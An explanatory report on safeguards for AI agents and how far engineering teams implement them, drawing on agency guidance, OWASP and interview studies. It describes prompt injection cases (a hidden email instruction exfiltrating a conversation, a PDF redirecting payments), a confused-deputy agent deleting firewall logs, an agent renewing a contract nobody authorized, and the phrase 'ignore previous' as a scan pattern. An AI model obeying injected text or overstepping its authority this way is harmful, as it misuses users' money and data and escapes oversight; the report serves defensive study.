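# Recommended safeguards for AI agents and what engineers can implement

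## What an AI agent is and which safeguards guidance recommends

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work towards a goal, choosing and carrying out several steps. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. With tools, it can search a mailbox, edit a file, run a command or send a payment, and use the result of one step to choose the next. Many agents also keep a memory between sessions and exchange messages with other agents. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that each of these additions to a plain chatbot also gives attackers more ways to attack it.

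Governments, industry groups and AI companies now publish security guidance for agents, and four recommendations recur. Intent validation means checking, before an action runs, that it serves what the user asked for. Input sanitization means removing, masking or blocking harmful content before the model or a tool receives it. Least privilege, a principle far older than language models, means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. Human approval means holding an action until a person allows it. All four sound reasonable, but it is much less obvious what an engineer has to build to implement them for an agent, or how to tell whether the result works.

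### How an agent handles one request

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, gives the example of an agent that processes invoices. A clerk in the accounts department might ask it to pay the invoices that managers approved this week.

The clerk's request first goes to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that supplies its context, runs its tool calls and can refuse them. The harness combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the clerk's request and a description of each available tool into one long text. The model reads this text and produces a tool call, a structured request to do something outside itself. Here the first call might be a request to the accounting system for all invoices marked as approved.

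At this point the model has only produced text, which has no effect on the outside world unless the harness runs the call. If it does, the harness adds the result to the context and passes the longer text back to the model. The next calls might open the first invoice, then fetch the matching purchase order, and later instruct the payment system to pay a supplier. The loop continues until the model produces a closing message to the clerk instead of another tool call.

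The most important moment for safeguards is between a tool call and its execution, when ordinary code can still block the call. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, a 2026 design proposal, treats model outputs as "proposals rather than commands" and requires each one to pass fixed policy checks before it runs. These checks are deterministic controls, meaning that they always give the same answer to the same request. A probabilistic control instead relies on a statistical model, which will sometimes block a harmless item (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative).

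The four safeguards apply at several points in and around the agent's loop. Input sanitization applies wherever text enters the context, which for the invoice agent includes the clerk's request, the supplier's PDF, any email about it and every tool result. It can also run in front of a tool, where code inspects the values the model has filled in. Intent validation happens after the model produces a tool call and before the harness runs it. Human approval happens at the same point, but the action waits for a person to approve it. Least privilege operates mostly outside the loop, in the list of tools, the credentials the harness holds and the rules of the payment system.

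A limit inside the payment system still applies even if the model is completely wrong and the harness lets the call through. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit and warns that a harness does not by itself isolate an agent from the machine or network around it.

### The renewal that nobody authorized

While processing invoices, OpenAI's hypothetical agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it because invoice processing depends on the service. Renewing means signing a contract, which nobody authorized the agent to do on the company's behalf, though the vendor may well be on the list of permitted payees and the amount may fall below the payment limit.

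OpenAI compares how an agent, an employee and a conventional program doing the same job would handle a renewal. The employee would recognize it as a new commitment and ask a superior. The program would stop because its rules don't cover renewals. The agent might infer that the renewal supports its task and try to pay. It has more freedom than the program but can't reliably judge when to stop and ask.

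None of the four safeguards fits this example well. Sanitization has nothing to remove, since the lapse notice is genuine. Least privilege fails if the engineer limited only payees and amounts, though a payment tool that accepted only the numbers of approved invoices would have blocked the payment. Intent validation addresses the right question, but it requires deciding whether keeping a signing service active is part of "processing invoices". Human approval works only if someone decided beforehand that renewals need it and the reviewer sees a new contract on the screen rather than a modest payment to a familiar vendor. OpenAI likewise says that reviewers need to see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination.

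*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) introduces a test set that separates legitimate use, scope violations without hostile intent, deliberate repurposing of an agent, and explicit attacks. The renewal is a scope violation without hostile intent, so a safeguard that engineers have tested only against attacks could miss it.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Attackers can also misdirect an agent through prompt injection, which is text in something the agent reads that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. This is possible because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the supplier's PDF all reach the model as text. Velida, a software developer who describes securing a small health-data agent in *Preventing Agent Goal Hijack in AI Agents*, writes that the root cause is the model's inability to reliably distinguish its instructions from related content.

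An attacker can type the text directly into the conversation or plant it where the agent will come across it later, which is harder to notice. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a case modelled on EchoLeak, a real attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Someone outside a company sends in an email with a hidden instruction to reply with the full conversation and earlier attachments. When an employee later asks the assistant to summarize the thread, it follows the instruction and sends them out, even though the employee has clicked on nothing suspicious. The invoice agent faces the same danger from any supplier whose PDF it opens, because the small print could contain an instruction to use a different bank account.

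A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Joint guidance on agents from national cyber agencies, including the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), gives the example of a procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to modify contracts and approve payments. These actions trigger no alerts, and in the logs they look like normal activity by a trusted agent.

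Prompt injection and the confused deputy problem often occur together, but they are different. Prompt injection is a way of getting a wrong instruction into an agent. A confused deputy is an agent that uses its own authority to do something the requester isn't allowed to do, which can happen without any hidden text. In another scenario from the agencies, an employee outside the privileged IT group openly asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has write access to the whole file system. A filter for planted instructions would have found little to flag, but a check of the employee's permissions would have blocked the log cleanup.

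### What the six agencies and OWASP ask for

The agencies' joint guidance is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre dates to 1 May 2026. The other five signatories are ASD's ACSC, the United States' Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre. The agencies group their advice by stage: designing, developing, deploying and operating an agent.

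The main industry counterpart, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, came out five months earlier, on 9 December 2025. OWASP (2025), a non-profit organisation known for its ranked lists of software weaknesses, developed it with more than 100 experts. OWASP organises the list by risk instead of by stage. The first entry is "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker redirects what the agent is trying to do, and that entry alone includes all four safeguards. Tool misuse and the abuse of identity and privilege come next. The launch statement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), links six of the ten entries to a named incident or exploit.

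| Safeguard | ASD's ACSC and its five partners | OWASP on goal hijack, as Velida quotes it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent validation | "Validate context to ensure the system correctly interprets intent before execution" | "validate both user intent and agent intent" before goal-changing or high-impact actions |
| Input sanitization | "Implement robust input validation and sanitisation for all agent inputs" | "Sanitize and validate any connected data source" |
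| Least privilege | "Limit privileges of AI agents to the minimum required for its task" | "enforcing least privilege for agent tools" |
| Human approval | No high-impact actions "without prior human approval" | "requiring human approval" for high-impact or goal-changing actions |

The agencies and OWASP recommend different checks on intent. The agencies want the system to interpret the request correctly, and they list this under input management, next to the filters. OWASP wants a check on the action the agent is about to take. The invoice agent could pass the first test and fail the second, since it may understand that the clerk wants invoices processed and still propose the renewal as a way to get that done. Elsewhere, the agencies come closer to OWASP by suggesting a second agent that validates new tasks against policy.

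OWASP also recommends that when an action departs from the original task, the system should pause or block it, show the deviation to a reviewer and record it. But OWASP allows the confirmation to come from a person, a policy engine or the platform's own guardrails, so two companies could follow the recommendation with very different systems.

OWASP gives more concrete advice on inputs than the agencies do. It names techniques, including scanning for text that carries instructions and "content disarm and reconstruction", which takes a file apart and rebuilds it from the safe pieces. The agencies ask for prompt injection filters and "semantic analysis" without describing either. They write that strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks.

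The guidance gives the most usable detail on least privilege. The agencies ask that an agent receive credentials only when it needs them for a privileged action, and that a central service verify identity and authorization on each request. Their appendix adds limits on the exact resources, operations and timeframes. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author sat on OWASP's review board, reports that the Top 10 has close equivalents, with permissions that cover one task and then expire, and fresh authorization for each action. An engineer can recognize all of these as parts of a system. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), OWASP's agent documents use the name "Intent Gate" for the checkpoint that enforces least privilege for each tool. That name could lead a team to believe it has covered intent validation when it has only checked permissions.

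The agencies say that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need human approval. Their examples are system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. Their general test is whether an error would have serious consequences, which would also cover a contract renewal, though they don't list one. They tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but leave each organisation to set its own threshold for approval.

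The same advice has circulated among overlapping groups of experts, so the agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation. The agencies recommend OWASP's risk lists for threat modelling and include the agentic Top 10 among their resources. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the OWASP list, names NCSC and the US standards body NIST among those consulted on it. The advice may well be good, but its repetition does not show that anyone has measured its effect.

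The agencies acknowledge "gaps in agentic AI cyber security tooling" and immature standards. They also warn that evaluation methods can be sensitive to minor changes of wording, vary by scenario and capture real conditions only in part, which can make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, a July 2026 engineering study, describes an attempt to package security controls for coding agents so that an organisation could roll them out widely. The researchers ran into the tooling gap when they evaluated several products that filter malicious content, and they left out the whole category because they judged it not mature enough.

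The joint guidance therefore states that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out the invoice agent, and the agencies' own procurement scenario shows why. But the same document also gives plenty of advice about high-impact actions, so the agencies evidently expect organisations to go beyond low-risk tasks. OpenAI, which sells agents, instead suggests starting with a narrow purpose and expanding an agent's capabilities as evidence accumulates that the limits on it hold. That policy is sensible only if a team can obtain such evidence.

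### Five questions and three ratings

Five questions help to separate a recommendation that an engineer can carry out from one that only expresses a hope.

1. Is the component specified? An engineer should be able to tell what to build and where it goes. Velida's health-data agent shows the contrast well. For tool inputs there is working code: a tool accepts a date only in a valid format, refuses a range longer than 365 days and returns at most 50 records at a time. For runtime intent validation there is a hypothetical loop with comments where the checks would go, one of them asking whether the agent's behaviour has "deviated from baseline".

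2. Would two engineers apply the same decision rule? "No more than 50 records" leaves no room for disagreement. "High-impact" leaves plenty. One engineer might class the subscription renewal as a routine payment below the limit, and a colleague might class it as a legal commitment. Both would have followed the guidance as written.

3. Can a test or an error rate be produced? Velida has unit tests, small automatic checks which confirm that the tools reject bad values, and readily concedes that they do not show whether the agent as a whole resists hijacking. The choice of test matters too. LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10* is a company's attempt to turn the OWASP list into pass-or-fail checks, with one set built for agents that run on Anthropic's platform. One check passes if the system prompt instructs the agent to treat inputs as untrusted, which reveals nothing about whether the agent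 does so. For intent validation, the only check is whether the application has human approval gates for the actions its operator has marked as high-risk. Another evaluation is more convincing: it runs an automated attacker against the agent over many turns and judges whether the attack succeeded.

4. Does the safeguard hold when an attacker adapts? Velida suggests scanning data for known phrases such as "ignore previous". An attacker who learns of the scan can choose other words. The cap of 50 records is indifferent to wording, although an attacker might still ask for many pages in a row. A low error rate on a fixed collection of old attacks therefore says little about an opponent who can keep trying.

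5. What does it cost in money, time and usefulness? Extra checks can mean extra computing and slower work. Developers in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), an interview study, found that restricting an agent narrowed what it could do and made it less flexible. Approval requests use up people's time and can lead to approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person is asked to approve many actions. OpenAI adds that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push staff towards tools with less oversight, in which case the safeguard has made matters worse.

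The answers determine which of three ratings a safeguard gets. A safeguard is enforceable if a deterministic check can carry it out and an engineer can test that check. It is measurable if it relies on the judgement of a statistical model or a person, but someone can estimate how often that judgement is wrong. It is aspirational if no agreed test shows whether it is in place.

The ratings apply to what a team builds, and parts of the same recommendation can deserve different ratings. For example, to limit an agent to "the minimum required for its task", code can enforce a list of permitted tools, and a test can confirm that the agent can't reach any others. But someone has to decide whether that list is the minimum before the code is useful. OpenAI similarly distinguishes enforced controls, such as a payment threshold, from advisory checks, such as a model that reviews an action and recommends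 escalation. It advises against relying on an advisory check alone to prevent an effect that must never happen automatically.

An enforceable safeguard can still be insufficient. A payment threshold is deterministic, takes few resources to run and is easy to test, but it would not have stopped the subscription renewal, because the amount was not the problem.

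## What development teams build and what stops them

An engineer who wanted to protect the invoice agent with more than a payment threshold would probably start with the controls that come with the agent platform. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) inventories such controls as of April 2026, covering 21 agent products, 59 research papers and 26 security plugins, which are add-ons that scan, filter or restrict an agent.

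### Controls in 21 agent products

Sixteen of the 21 products have scope limits, settings that determine which tools, files, networks or accounts the agent can reach. Fifteen have human approval, which the inventory calls runtime approval. Fourteen have written policy, which lets someone write rules for what the agent may do. No product has intent anchoring, in which the system checks the agent's actions against the user's original request. None has trust labeling, in which someone marks data sources or tools as trusted or untrusted and the system uses those marks to decide what later actions may do with the data.

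| Control | Products (of 21) | Plugins (of 26) | Papers (of 59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| Runtime approval | 15 | 4 | 5 |
| Written policy | 14 | 8 | 13 |
| Trust labeling | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Intent anchoring | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Scope limits are a form of least privilege, and intent anchoring is the closest match to intent validation as OWASP describes it. Input sanitization has no row because Wang and colleagues counted only mechanisms in which a person takes part in a security decision, at least implicitly. They excluded purely automated defences, such as a filter that scans incoming email without consulting anyone, regardless of how many products use them.

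The researchers chose "widely used" platforms for coding, computer use and enterprise work, but gave no threshold for wide use. The sample includes Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, the code editor Cursor and Amazon's Bedrock. They relied on official documentation, engineering blogs, public incident reports and system cards, the reports that developers release alongside a model. They did not test the products. For the research papers, they searched the main conferences in security, systems, machine learning, software engineering and language processing from 2022 onwards, along with preprints.

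Two researchers independently labelled a random fifth of the papers and products, then compared their labels and agreed on the five categories. One researcher labelled the rest, and the other spot-checked them. Most entries therefore reflect one person's reading of a paper or of what a vendor chose to publish.

The detailed lists do not fully match the headline figures. The 14 entries under written policy include three for Claude Code and two for Cursor, which leaves 11 distinct products. The list for runtime approval appears to name 13 products, not the 15 in the headline figure. Even on these lower counts, more than half of the products have each control, so the general pattern holds, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

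Wang and colleagues also describe a mismatch between research and industry, but they claim more than their counts support. Their abstract says academics study intent anchoring and trust labeling most heavily. By their count, though, written policy has 13 papers, more than either of those categories, and intent anchoring has only as many as runtime approval. They do list 13 published research designs in two categories for which they found no counterpart in any product.

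### Strong and weak versions of the same control

Products that have written policies can differ greatly in how well they protect users. In Codex or Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, a rule can be an entry in a configuration file, and ordinary code checks tool calls against it. Claude Code also lets users write instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which becomes part of the model's context, but these are enforced only by the model's tendency to follow them. Wang and colleagues found that five of the 14 policy entries relied on this kind of instruction, which they consider no better than asking the agent to promise to behave. A prompt injection that contradicts the file can override it.

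The configuration rule counts as enforceable because an engineer can test it. The instruction file is measurable at best, and only if someone estimates how often the model disobeys it. Ordinary users mostly get the weaker safeguard because they write their rules in plain language, while developers and administrators can write rules that code enforces. A clerk who wrote "never sign new contracts" in an instruction file would have less protection than an administrator who removed the agent's access to the contract tool.

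Approval requests vary just as much. Manus, a general-purpose agent, and ChatGPT, when it calls outside services, ask for permission by default but give almost no detail about the action. Claude Code shows the raw command, which a programmer can judge but most other people can't. For file edits, it shows the proposed changes. Cursor and GitHub's Copilot CLI have modes that skip approval. The figure of 15 therefore covers products that can ask for approval, even if they don't always ask or the user doesn't understand the request.

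Scope limits range from a list of forbidden commands to a separate virtual machine. An application bug or a successful injection might get around the list. Many products combine two or three layers. Default settings also matter. Codex starts with network access off, while Aider, an open-source coding agent, has no sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts what a program can access).

### Why adoption does not show effectiveness

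The two zeros in the inventory depend partly on how the researchers defined their categories. Salesforce labels data inside its agent platform, but Wang and colleagues excluded those labels because users never see them. This seems inconsistent, since they count intent anchoring as a category even though they treat it as typically invisible to users. CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, can have a second model audit an agent's output, which the researchers classified as written policy. They acknowledge that vendors may run mechanisms they have not disclosed. A zero therefore means that the researchers found no public description of a control that fitted their definition, and some of these products may well run automated checks on their agents' actions.

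Wang and colleagues nevertheless treat the pattern as strong evidence. They call the 21 independently built systems a "natural experiment" and say the convergence on human-centred controls confirms that people are a more reliable check than a model. They also argue that users' requests are too imprecise to judge every action against, and that some of the missing context exists only in the user's head, so no model could recover it. Finally, they argue that an attacker who can mislead an agent's model may be able to mislead a second model that supervises it.

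The adoption figures do little to support those arguments, though the arguments may be right. A natural experiment needs outcomes to compare, and the inventory has none, such as how many attacks each product blocked, how many mistakes it prevented or how many legitimate actions it refused. A vendor might add an approval request because it is quick to build, because competitors have one, or because it shifts responsibility to the user. The same authors describe current human participation as "broken" and write that repeated requests turn users into "OK-button machines". If such a common control can be this flawed, popularity is poor evidence that a control works, and one that no vendor has adopted may still be good.

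The paper calls the absence of intent anchoring puzzling because the safeguard requires nothing extra from users. It suggests that customers see little value in a safeguard they never notice, and that users find it hard to forgive an agent that refuses a request for no visible reason. It tests neither explanation. Both concern the user's experience, but a safeguard that requires nothing extra from users can still take developers a lot of work.

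### What 35 IBM developers built

For *The Perils of Agency*, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and IBM interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams. All had worked on reducing the risks of an agent with human users. Their agents handled customer support (seven developers), information technology (seven), internal corporate services (six) and other work, including banking and legal compliance.

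Each developer first filled in a questionnaire. They chose the three principles that most concerned them from a list of eight, which included reliability and accountability, and rated how relevant various risks were to their product. In an interview of about an hour, they then ranked five of the relevant risks and explained the order. Finally, they chose one risk that their team had tried to reduce and drew a "bow-tie" diagram of it, a technique from safety engineering. The risk goes in the middle, with its possible causes on the left and consequences on the right. The developers added the controls they had used to prevent the causes or reduce the consequences, and described the difficulties and trade-offs of each.

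The researchers then counted how many people raised each theme. Each diagram covered only one risk, so the counts aren't adoption rates. A developer who diagrammed the risk of inaccurate answers might not have mentioned the same product's strict access controls.

| Control | Developers (of 35) | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on adaptability | 15 | Fixed workflows, hard-coded steps, restricted response formats |
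| Action validation | 14 | A second model or agent that checks output, reasoning or tool use |
| Data-flow sanitization | 11 | File checks, filters on instructions, dummy or masked personal data |
| Access control | 9 | The user's own permissions applied to the agent, banned combinations of tools |
| Limits on the environment | 8 | Narrowly specified tools, reversible actions |
| Human confirmation | 7 | Approval or revision of actions and plans |
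| Limits on goals | 5 | Easier problems, human checks partway through long tasks |

In the interviews, developers mostly wanted action validation to check whether the agent had done its task correctly, which is different from intent validation. One had built a validator agent that checked whether another agent's explanation matched the steps it recommended. Another team checked tool results before passing them to other services. Either check could approve the invoice agent's subscription renewal if the agent explained its reasoning consistently and filled in the payment correctly.

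Six developers worked on understanding the user's request, which is closer to what the national cyber agencies mean by validating intent. One team added a step that turned vague requests, such as writing a policy that protects the user's data, into sequences of more specific actions. This may help the agent start in the right direction, but it does not check what the agent does afterwards.

The developers sanitized both inputs and outputs. They checked uploaded files, filtered harmful instructions and replaced personal details in inputs with dummy data. They also masked sensitive information in outputs, which required some knowledge of the task. The developer of a banking agent pointed out that customers sometimes need to see details such as transaction IDs, so a filter that always hid them would make the agent less useful.

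Some teams controlled access by giving the agent only the permissions of the person using it. This would have stopped the software-update agent from deleting firewall logs for an employee who lacked the authority to do so. One developer described a rule against combining certain tools. For example, an agent might be allowed to use a confidential sales database and Google Search separately, but never together, because confidential data could end up in a search query. A conventional list of permitted tools would not prevent this.

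Seven developers described human confirmation, for instance before an agent ran a function that deleted a policy. Others let users revise the agent's plan. Given how the researchers collected the number, it is not evidence that developers lack interest in human oversight. It is still surprisingly low, since approval is one of the most common controls in the inventory. However, the inventory includes many coding tools, while the IBM developers worked on agents for many kinds of business.

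### Safer agents with less autonomy

The researchers found that developers often made their agents safer by making them less agentic. The researchers used "agentic" to describe four characteristics: acting with little supervision, working in a complex environment of tools and data, pursuing complex goals, and adapting to unexpected situations. Developers limited all four, most often adaptability.

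One developer's team replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own queries for Jira, a system for tracking work, because the team wanted "a more adaptable solution". This made the results less repeatable, since the agent might handle similar requests in different ways. The developer said the team's agent now ran as a "predefined workflow" instead of a fully adaptable one. Other developers hard-coded part of an agent's recommendations, confined it to a fixed map of steps or gave it easier problems.

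Such limits help because engineers have fewer actions to anticipate when they write checks. If the invoice agent can only retrieve approved invoices, match them to purchase orders and pay the exact amounts, it has no option to renew the subscription, and an engineer can write and test a rule for each step. If the agent can choose any action that seems to support invoice processing, someone has to judge each new action as it comes up, and that judgement is much harder to turn into code.

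A fixed workflow can't send an email about a missing purchase order unless someone planned for that step. Twelve developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and the agent's performance. One said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". If a team adds enough restrictions, it ends up rebuilding the conventional program that the agent was supposed to improve on, with a language model handling some of the text.

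Whether this is a failure depends on what the team needed. The researchers present it as a tension that better tools might ease, since companies add autonomy to make products valuable and developers then remove some of it to make them safe. But for invoice payments, a fixed workflow may be the right design, and the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks supports that choice. The guidance is less clear about the drawbacks of restricting an agent. Granting "the minimum required" seems to have no drawback when the task is fixed, but an agent's task often isn't, and the access that a team removes may be what allowed the agent to handle an unusual case.

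The finding is also partly a result of the researchers' framework. They defined an agent by the four characteristics before sorting the controls, so any restriction on tools or goals counts as a reduction in agency. Other controls in the interviews fit the pattern less neatly. Thirteen developers made agents' behaviour more visible through records, explanations or links to sources, which need not limit what an agent can do. Masking a customer's personal details doesn't necessarily make the agent less autonomous either. Limiting agency was a recurring approach, and a common one for adaptability, but developers also used others.

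### What stops teams from building more

The most common obstacle was engineering cost, which 22 of the 35 developers raised. A control has to work with the agent's prompts, tools, memory and communication with other systems, and someone has to maintain it as new prompt injections and other risks appear. Some costs recur each time the agent runs, and six developers said that extra checks made the agent less cost-efficient. These costs could explain the absence of intent anchoring, though Wang and colleagues do not consider this explanation. Checking every action against the user's request may require no effort from the user, but if a second model does this, the developer has to pay for that model, maintain it and deal with its mistakes.

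Seventeen developers worried that the controls were inconsistent. Validator agents and many filters rely on language models, so they can share the weaknesses of the agent they supervise. One developer said that adding such a control introduced "another point of failure". Developers had the same concern about access rules, which aren't deterministic if a team writes them as instructions to the model. One who feared that an agent would break such rules said that "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints". Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in instruction files.

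The next obstacle, raised by 15 developers, was unclear ownership. Agents often depend on components from several teams, and each team may see a risk as someone else's job. One developer accepted responsibility for making the agent as reproducible as possible but thought the organisation should deal with the remaining failures. Another team relied on a tool with a vulnerability in its code. The tool's owners didn't prioritise the problem, so the agent's developers had to look for a workaround. A recommendation to "grant least privilege" leaves unclear who must act in such a case, because the agent's developers may not control the tool's permissions.

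Thirteen developers said mature controls did not yet exist. One called steering agents "a very open area of research", although developers "desperately need" ways to do it. Existing methods worked in only some products. For example, developers couldn't make every action reversible or provide a backup for every tool. Six said their controls reduced a risk without removing it. One developer called their team's disclaimer about possible mistakes "a crappy solution".

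Ten developers had trouble assessing risks. One said there was almost no way to judge a legal compliance agent's answers correct or incorrect. Another couldn't get enough test examples from the client. General benchmarks were available for some tasks, but the developers doubted that these reflected how agents perform with real users and unreliable systems. This obstacle also makes the others harder to solve, because a team that can't measure a risk has no good way to choose between two controls or tell whether the one it built is worthwhile.

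Business priorities determined which risks received attention. Developers ranked a risk higher if it threatened the quality of the agent's work, user adoption, the safety of the live product or legal compliance. They also tended to prioritize risks that nobody yet knew how to reduce. Even so, ten said that work on these risks competed with other business goals, and nine cited a lack of time. One developer explained that the team had limited engineering capacity and had "prioritized other functionalities first".

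These findings all come from one company, IBM, and the researchers do not present them as representative of agent developers in general. IBM had an internal AI ethics board and software for managing AI risks, which many employers lack. The researchers also recruited only people who had already worked on agent risks. Both facts suggest that other teams may have fewer controls, although a small company might have less trouble with divided ownership. The obstacles may also reflect IBM's products, clients and internal structure.

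The evidence is what developers said about their own work. Nobody inspected the code or tested whether a validator caught errors. Three researchers, all working for IBM at the time, coded the interviews, though they developed the categories in discussion with colleagues outside the company. The study is therefore much better evidence of the kinds of obstacles teams meet than of how common each one is.

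### Security operations and healthcare

Security professionals also recommend more safeguards than they deploy. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The participants included analysts, engineers, managers and specialists who simulate attacks. All worked in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks. They sketched how they would like to use language models in their work, then discussed the risks and possible countermeasures. The researchers recorded whether each statement came from practical experience or was only imagined.

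Nearly all participants proposed retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents and supplies them to the model before it answers. They expected it to reduce invented answers, but only one mentioned using it in practice. Participants also suggested fine-tuning, which means training a model further on specialised data, but none had done it, and they said they lacked the data, resources or expertise. Almost all thought that running models on their own premises would easily solve the problem of data leaks. In the survey before the interviews, 19 reported using commercial cloud models at work.

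The method explains part of this gap, because people asked to brainstorm countermeasures will name some that they haven't built. The answers about hosting are stronger evidence of a gap, since many participants worked in a way that conflicted with the advice, though some may have kept sensitive data on separate systems. Thurner and colleagues also found organisations whose existing safeguards failed in use. One security chief reported that employees forwarded data to their private email accounts to paste it into ChatGPT.

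The study covers language-model tools in general, many of them simple assistants for writing reports or summarizing threats, so it can't show how these teams would secure an agent. Of the four recommended safeguards, it bears most directly on human approval. Participants described human review as standing practice, so for this safeguard, what teams do largely matches what is recommended. A team can introduce review without training a model or connecting new data sources, but keeping it up is harder. A few participants admitted that they did not always verify a model's output, and one manager described how people skip a review once, then again, until the model makes more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

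Published designs for healthcare agents look quite different. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 papers published between October 2023 and June 2025, selected from an initial 137 because a language model was the core of the agent and the task belonged to healthcare or medicine. The review rated each design on 29 features as fully, partially or not implemented.

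One feature was human control during a run, which meant a user could confirm, approve or redirect the agent while it was working. A design that only let a doctor read the final answer would not qualify. About 86% of the designs lacked this control entirely, and about 12% (six papers) implemented it fully. Even fewer, about 4%, fully implemented error recovery.

These figures are less alarming because roughly half of the designs only produce text. They take no actions that would need approval, and a doctor can disregard their advice. The designs that act are more worrying. Vatsal and colleagues rated 20 of the 49 as fully able to carry out actions through tools, and rated only one of those 20, DrugPilot, as also having full human control during a run.

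Even that result describes research papers, not how hospitals run these agents. A paper on diagnosis may omit an approval step because it has no bearing on the experiment, and a hospital could add one before using the system. The reviewers also rated conservatively, marking a feature as absent if a paper mentioned it without a concrete procedure. The review therefore shows only that researchers seldom designed or described human control as part of these agents, and its coverage ends in mid-2025.

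### What organisations report about themselves

Surveys reach many more people than interviews but usually give less detail about what the answers mean. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

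It is unclear who ran and paid for the survey, how respondents were recruited or exactly what they were asked, so a reader can't rule out that the survey steered them towards a particular product or conclusion. Zorz quotes an executive at Illumio, a security company, who comments on the results and recommends tighter limits on what agents can access.

The 70% figure means only that these organisations let agents take some actions without approval. Those actions could be as minor as sorting support tickets, and the organisations may still require approval for payments. The two percentages also don't show how many organisations both let agents act alone and lack a full record of what the agents did. Small changes in a question can greatly change the answers. Among the same respondents, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could audit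 every action.

When respondents named their two main controls for AI, only about a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, fewer than chose any other control. Yet scope limits were the most common control among the 21 products in the inventory. The two findings are compatible, since customers may never configure a setting that comes with a product, and a respondent limited to two answers may leave out a control that the organisation does use. The Illumio executive's explanation is that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, so organisations put off restricting it until they understand it better, and then rarely get round to it. The IBM developers said something similar about cost.

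## Checking an agent's actions against the user's intent

An organisation that has never defined what its agent may do can still try to compare each action with what the user asked for. The national cyber agencies and OWASP describe intent validation in different words, which suggests that the term can mean either understanding a request or judging an action. An engineer would build a separate component for each.

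### Understanding a request and judging an action

An agent first needs to understand what the user wants. If the clerk tells the invoice agent to "sort out" a supplier's account, that could mean paying the supplier, disputing a charge or closing the account, and a well-designed system would ask which. Wang and colleagues suggest asking users such questions before work starts, while they are still thinking about the task. They cite experiments in which software agents that could ask for clarification did up to 74% better than agents that couldn't.

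A team can test this component by writing vague requests and counting how often the system asks a useful question. But the component finishes before the agent opens the first invoice, so it can't catch the subscription renewal.

Neither component determines whether the user has the authority to make the request. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a customer service agent, which has to serve many people's goals without letting any of those people decide its permissions. An intent check would also have allowed the firewall-log cleanup, because the employee wanted it, so intent checks can't replace access rules.

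### A judge between the tool call and its execution

The check on actions usually works as follows.

1. The agent's model proposes a tool call, and the harness holds it.
2. Ordinary code handles the easy cases. Calls that only read permitted files can run immediately, and calls on a forbidden list go no further.
3. For the remaining calls, the harness sends a judge, normally a second language model, the user's request, some history and the proposed call with its arguments.
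4. The judge assesses what the call would do and whether the user authorized that effect.
5. The judge returns allow, block or ask. The harness runs an allowed call, sends a blocked one back to the agent with a reason, and holds the call for a person if the answer is ask.
6. The harness records the verdict and stops the agent after repeated blocks.

For the renewal, the judge would receive the clerk's request to pay this week's approved invoices and the proposed payment to the document-signing service. "Ask" is probably the best verdict, since the company may well want the subscription. OpenAI likewise recommends letting routine invoices proceed and sending new commitments to an independent approver.

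The harness also needs a rule for what to do when the judge returns no usable decision. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, asked a small model to review 160 requests and fill in a structured form for each. In repeated runs, between 117 and 124 of the answers contained no decision that the software could read. The software blocked all of those actions, so a count of blocked actions would have made these failures look like strict judgments. Forcing the output into a fixed format made every answer readable, though some of the decisions were still wrong.

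### Task Shield and plans fixed in advance

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, built an early judge of this kind to stop prompt injection. A language model first extracts every instruction from each message, including implied ones. Instructions from the user go on a list of user tasks. For an instruction from the agent or a tool result, the model gives a score between 0 and 1 for how much it contributes to each user task. If *s*(*e*, *t*) is the score of instruction *e* against task *t*, the system rejects *e* only when

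*s*(*e*, *t*₁) + *s*(*e*, *t*₂) + … + *s*(*e*, *t*ₙ) = 0.

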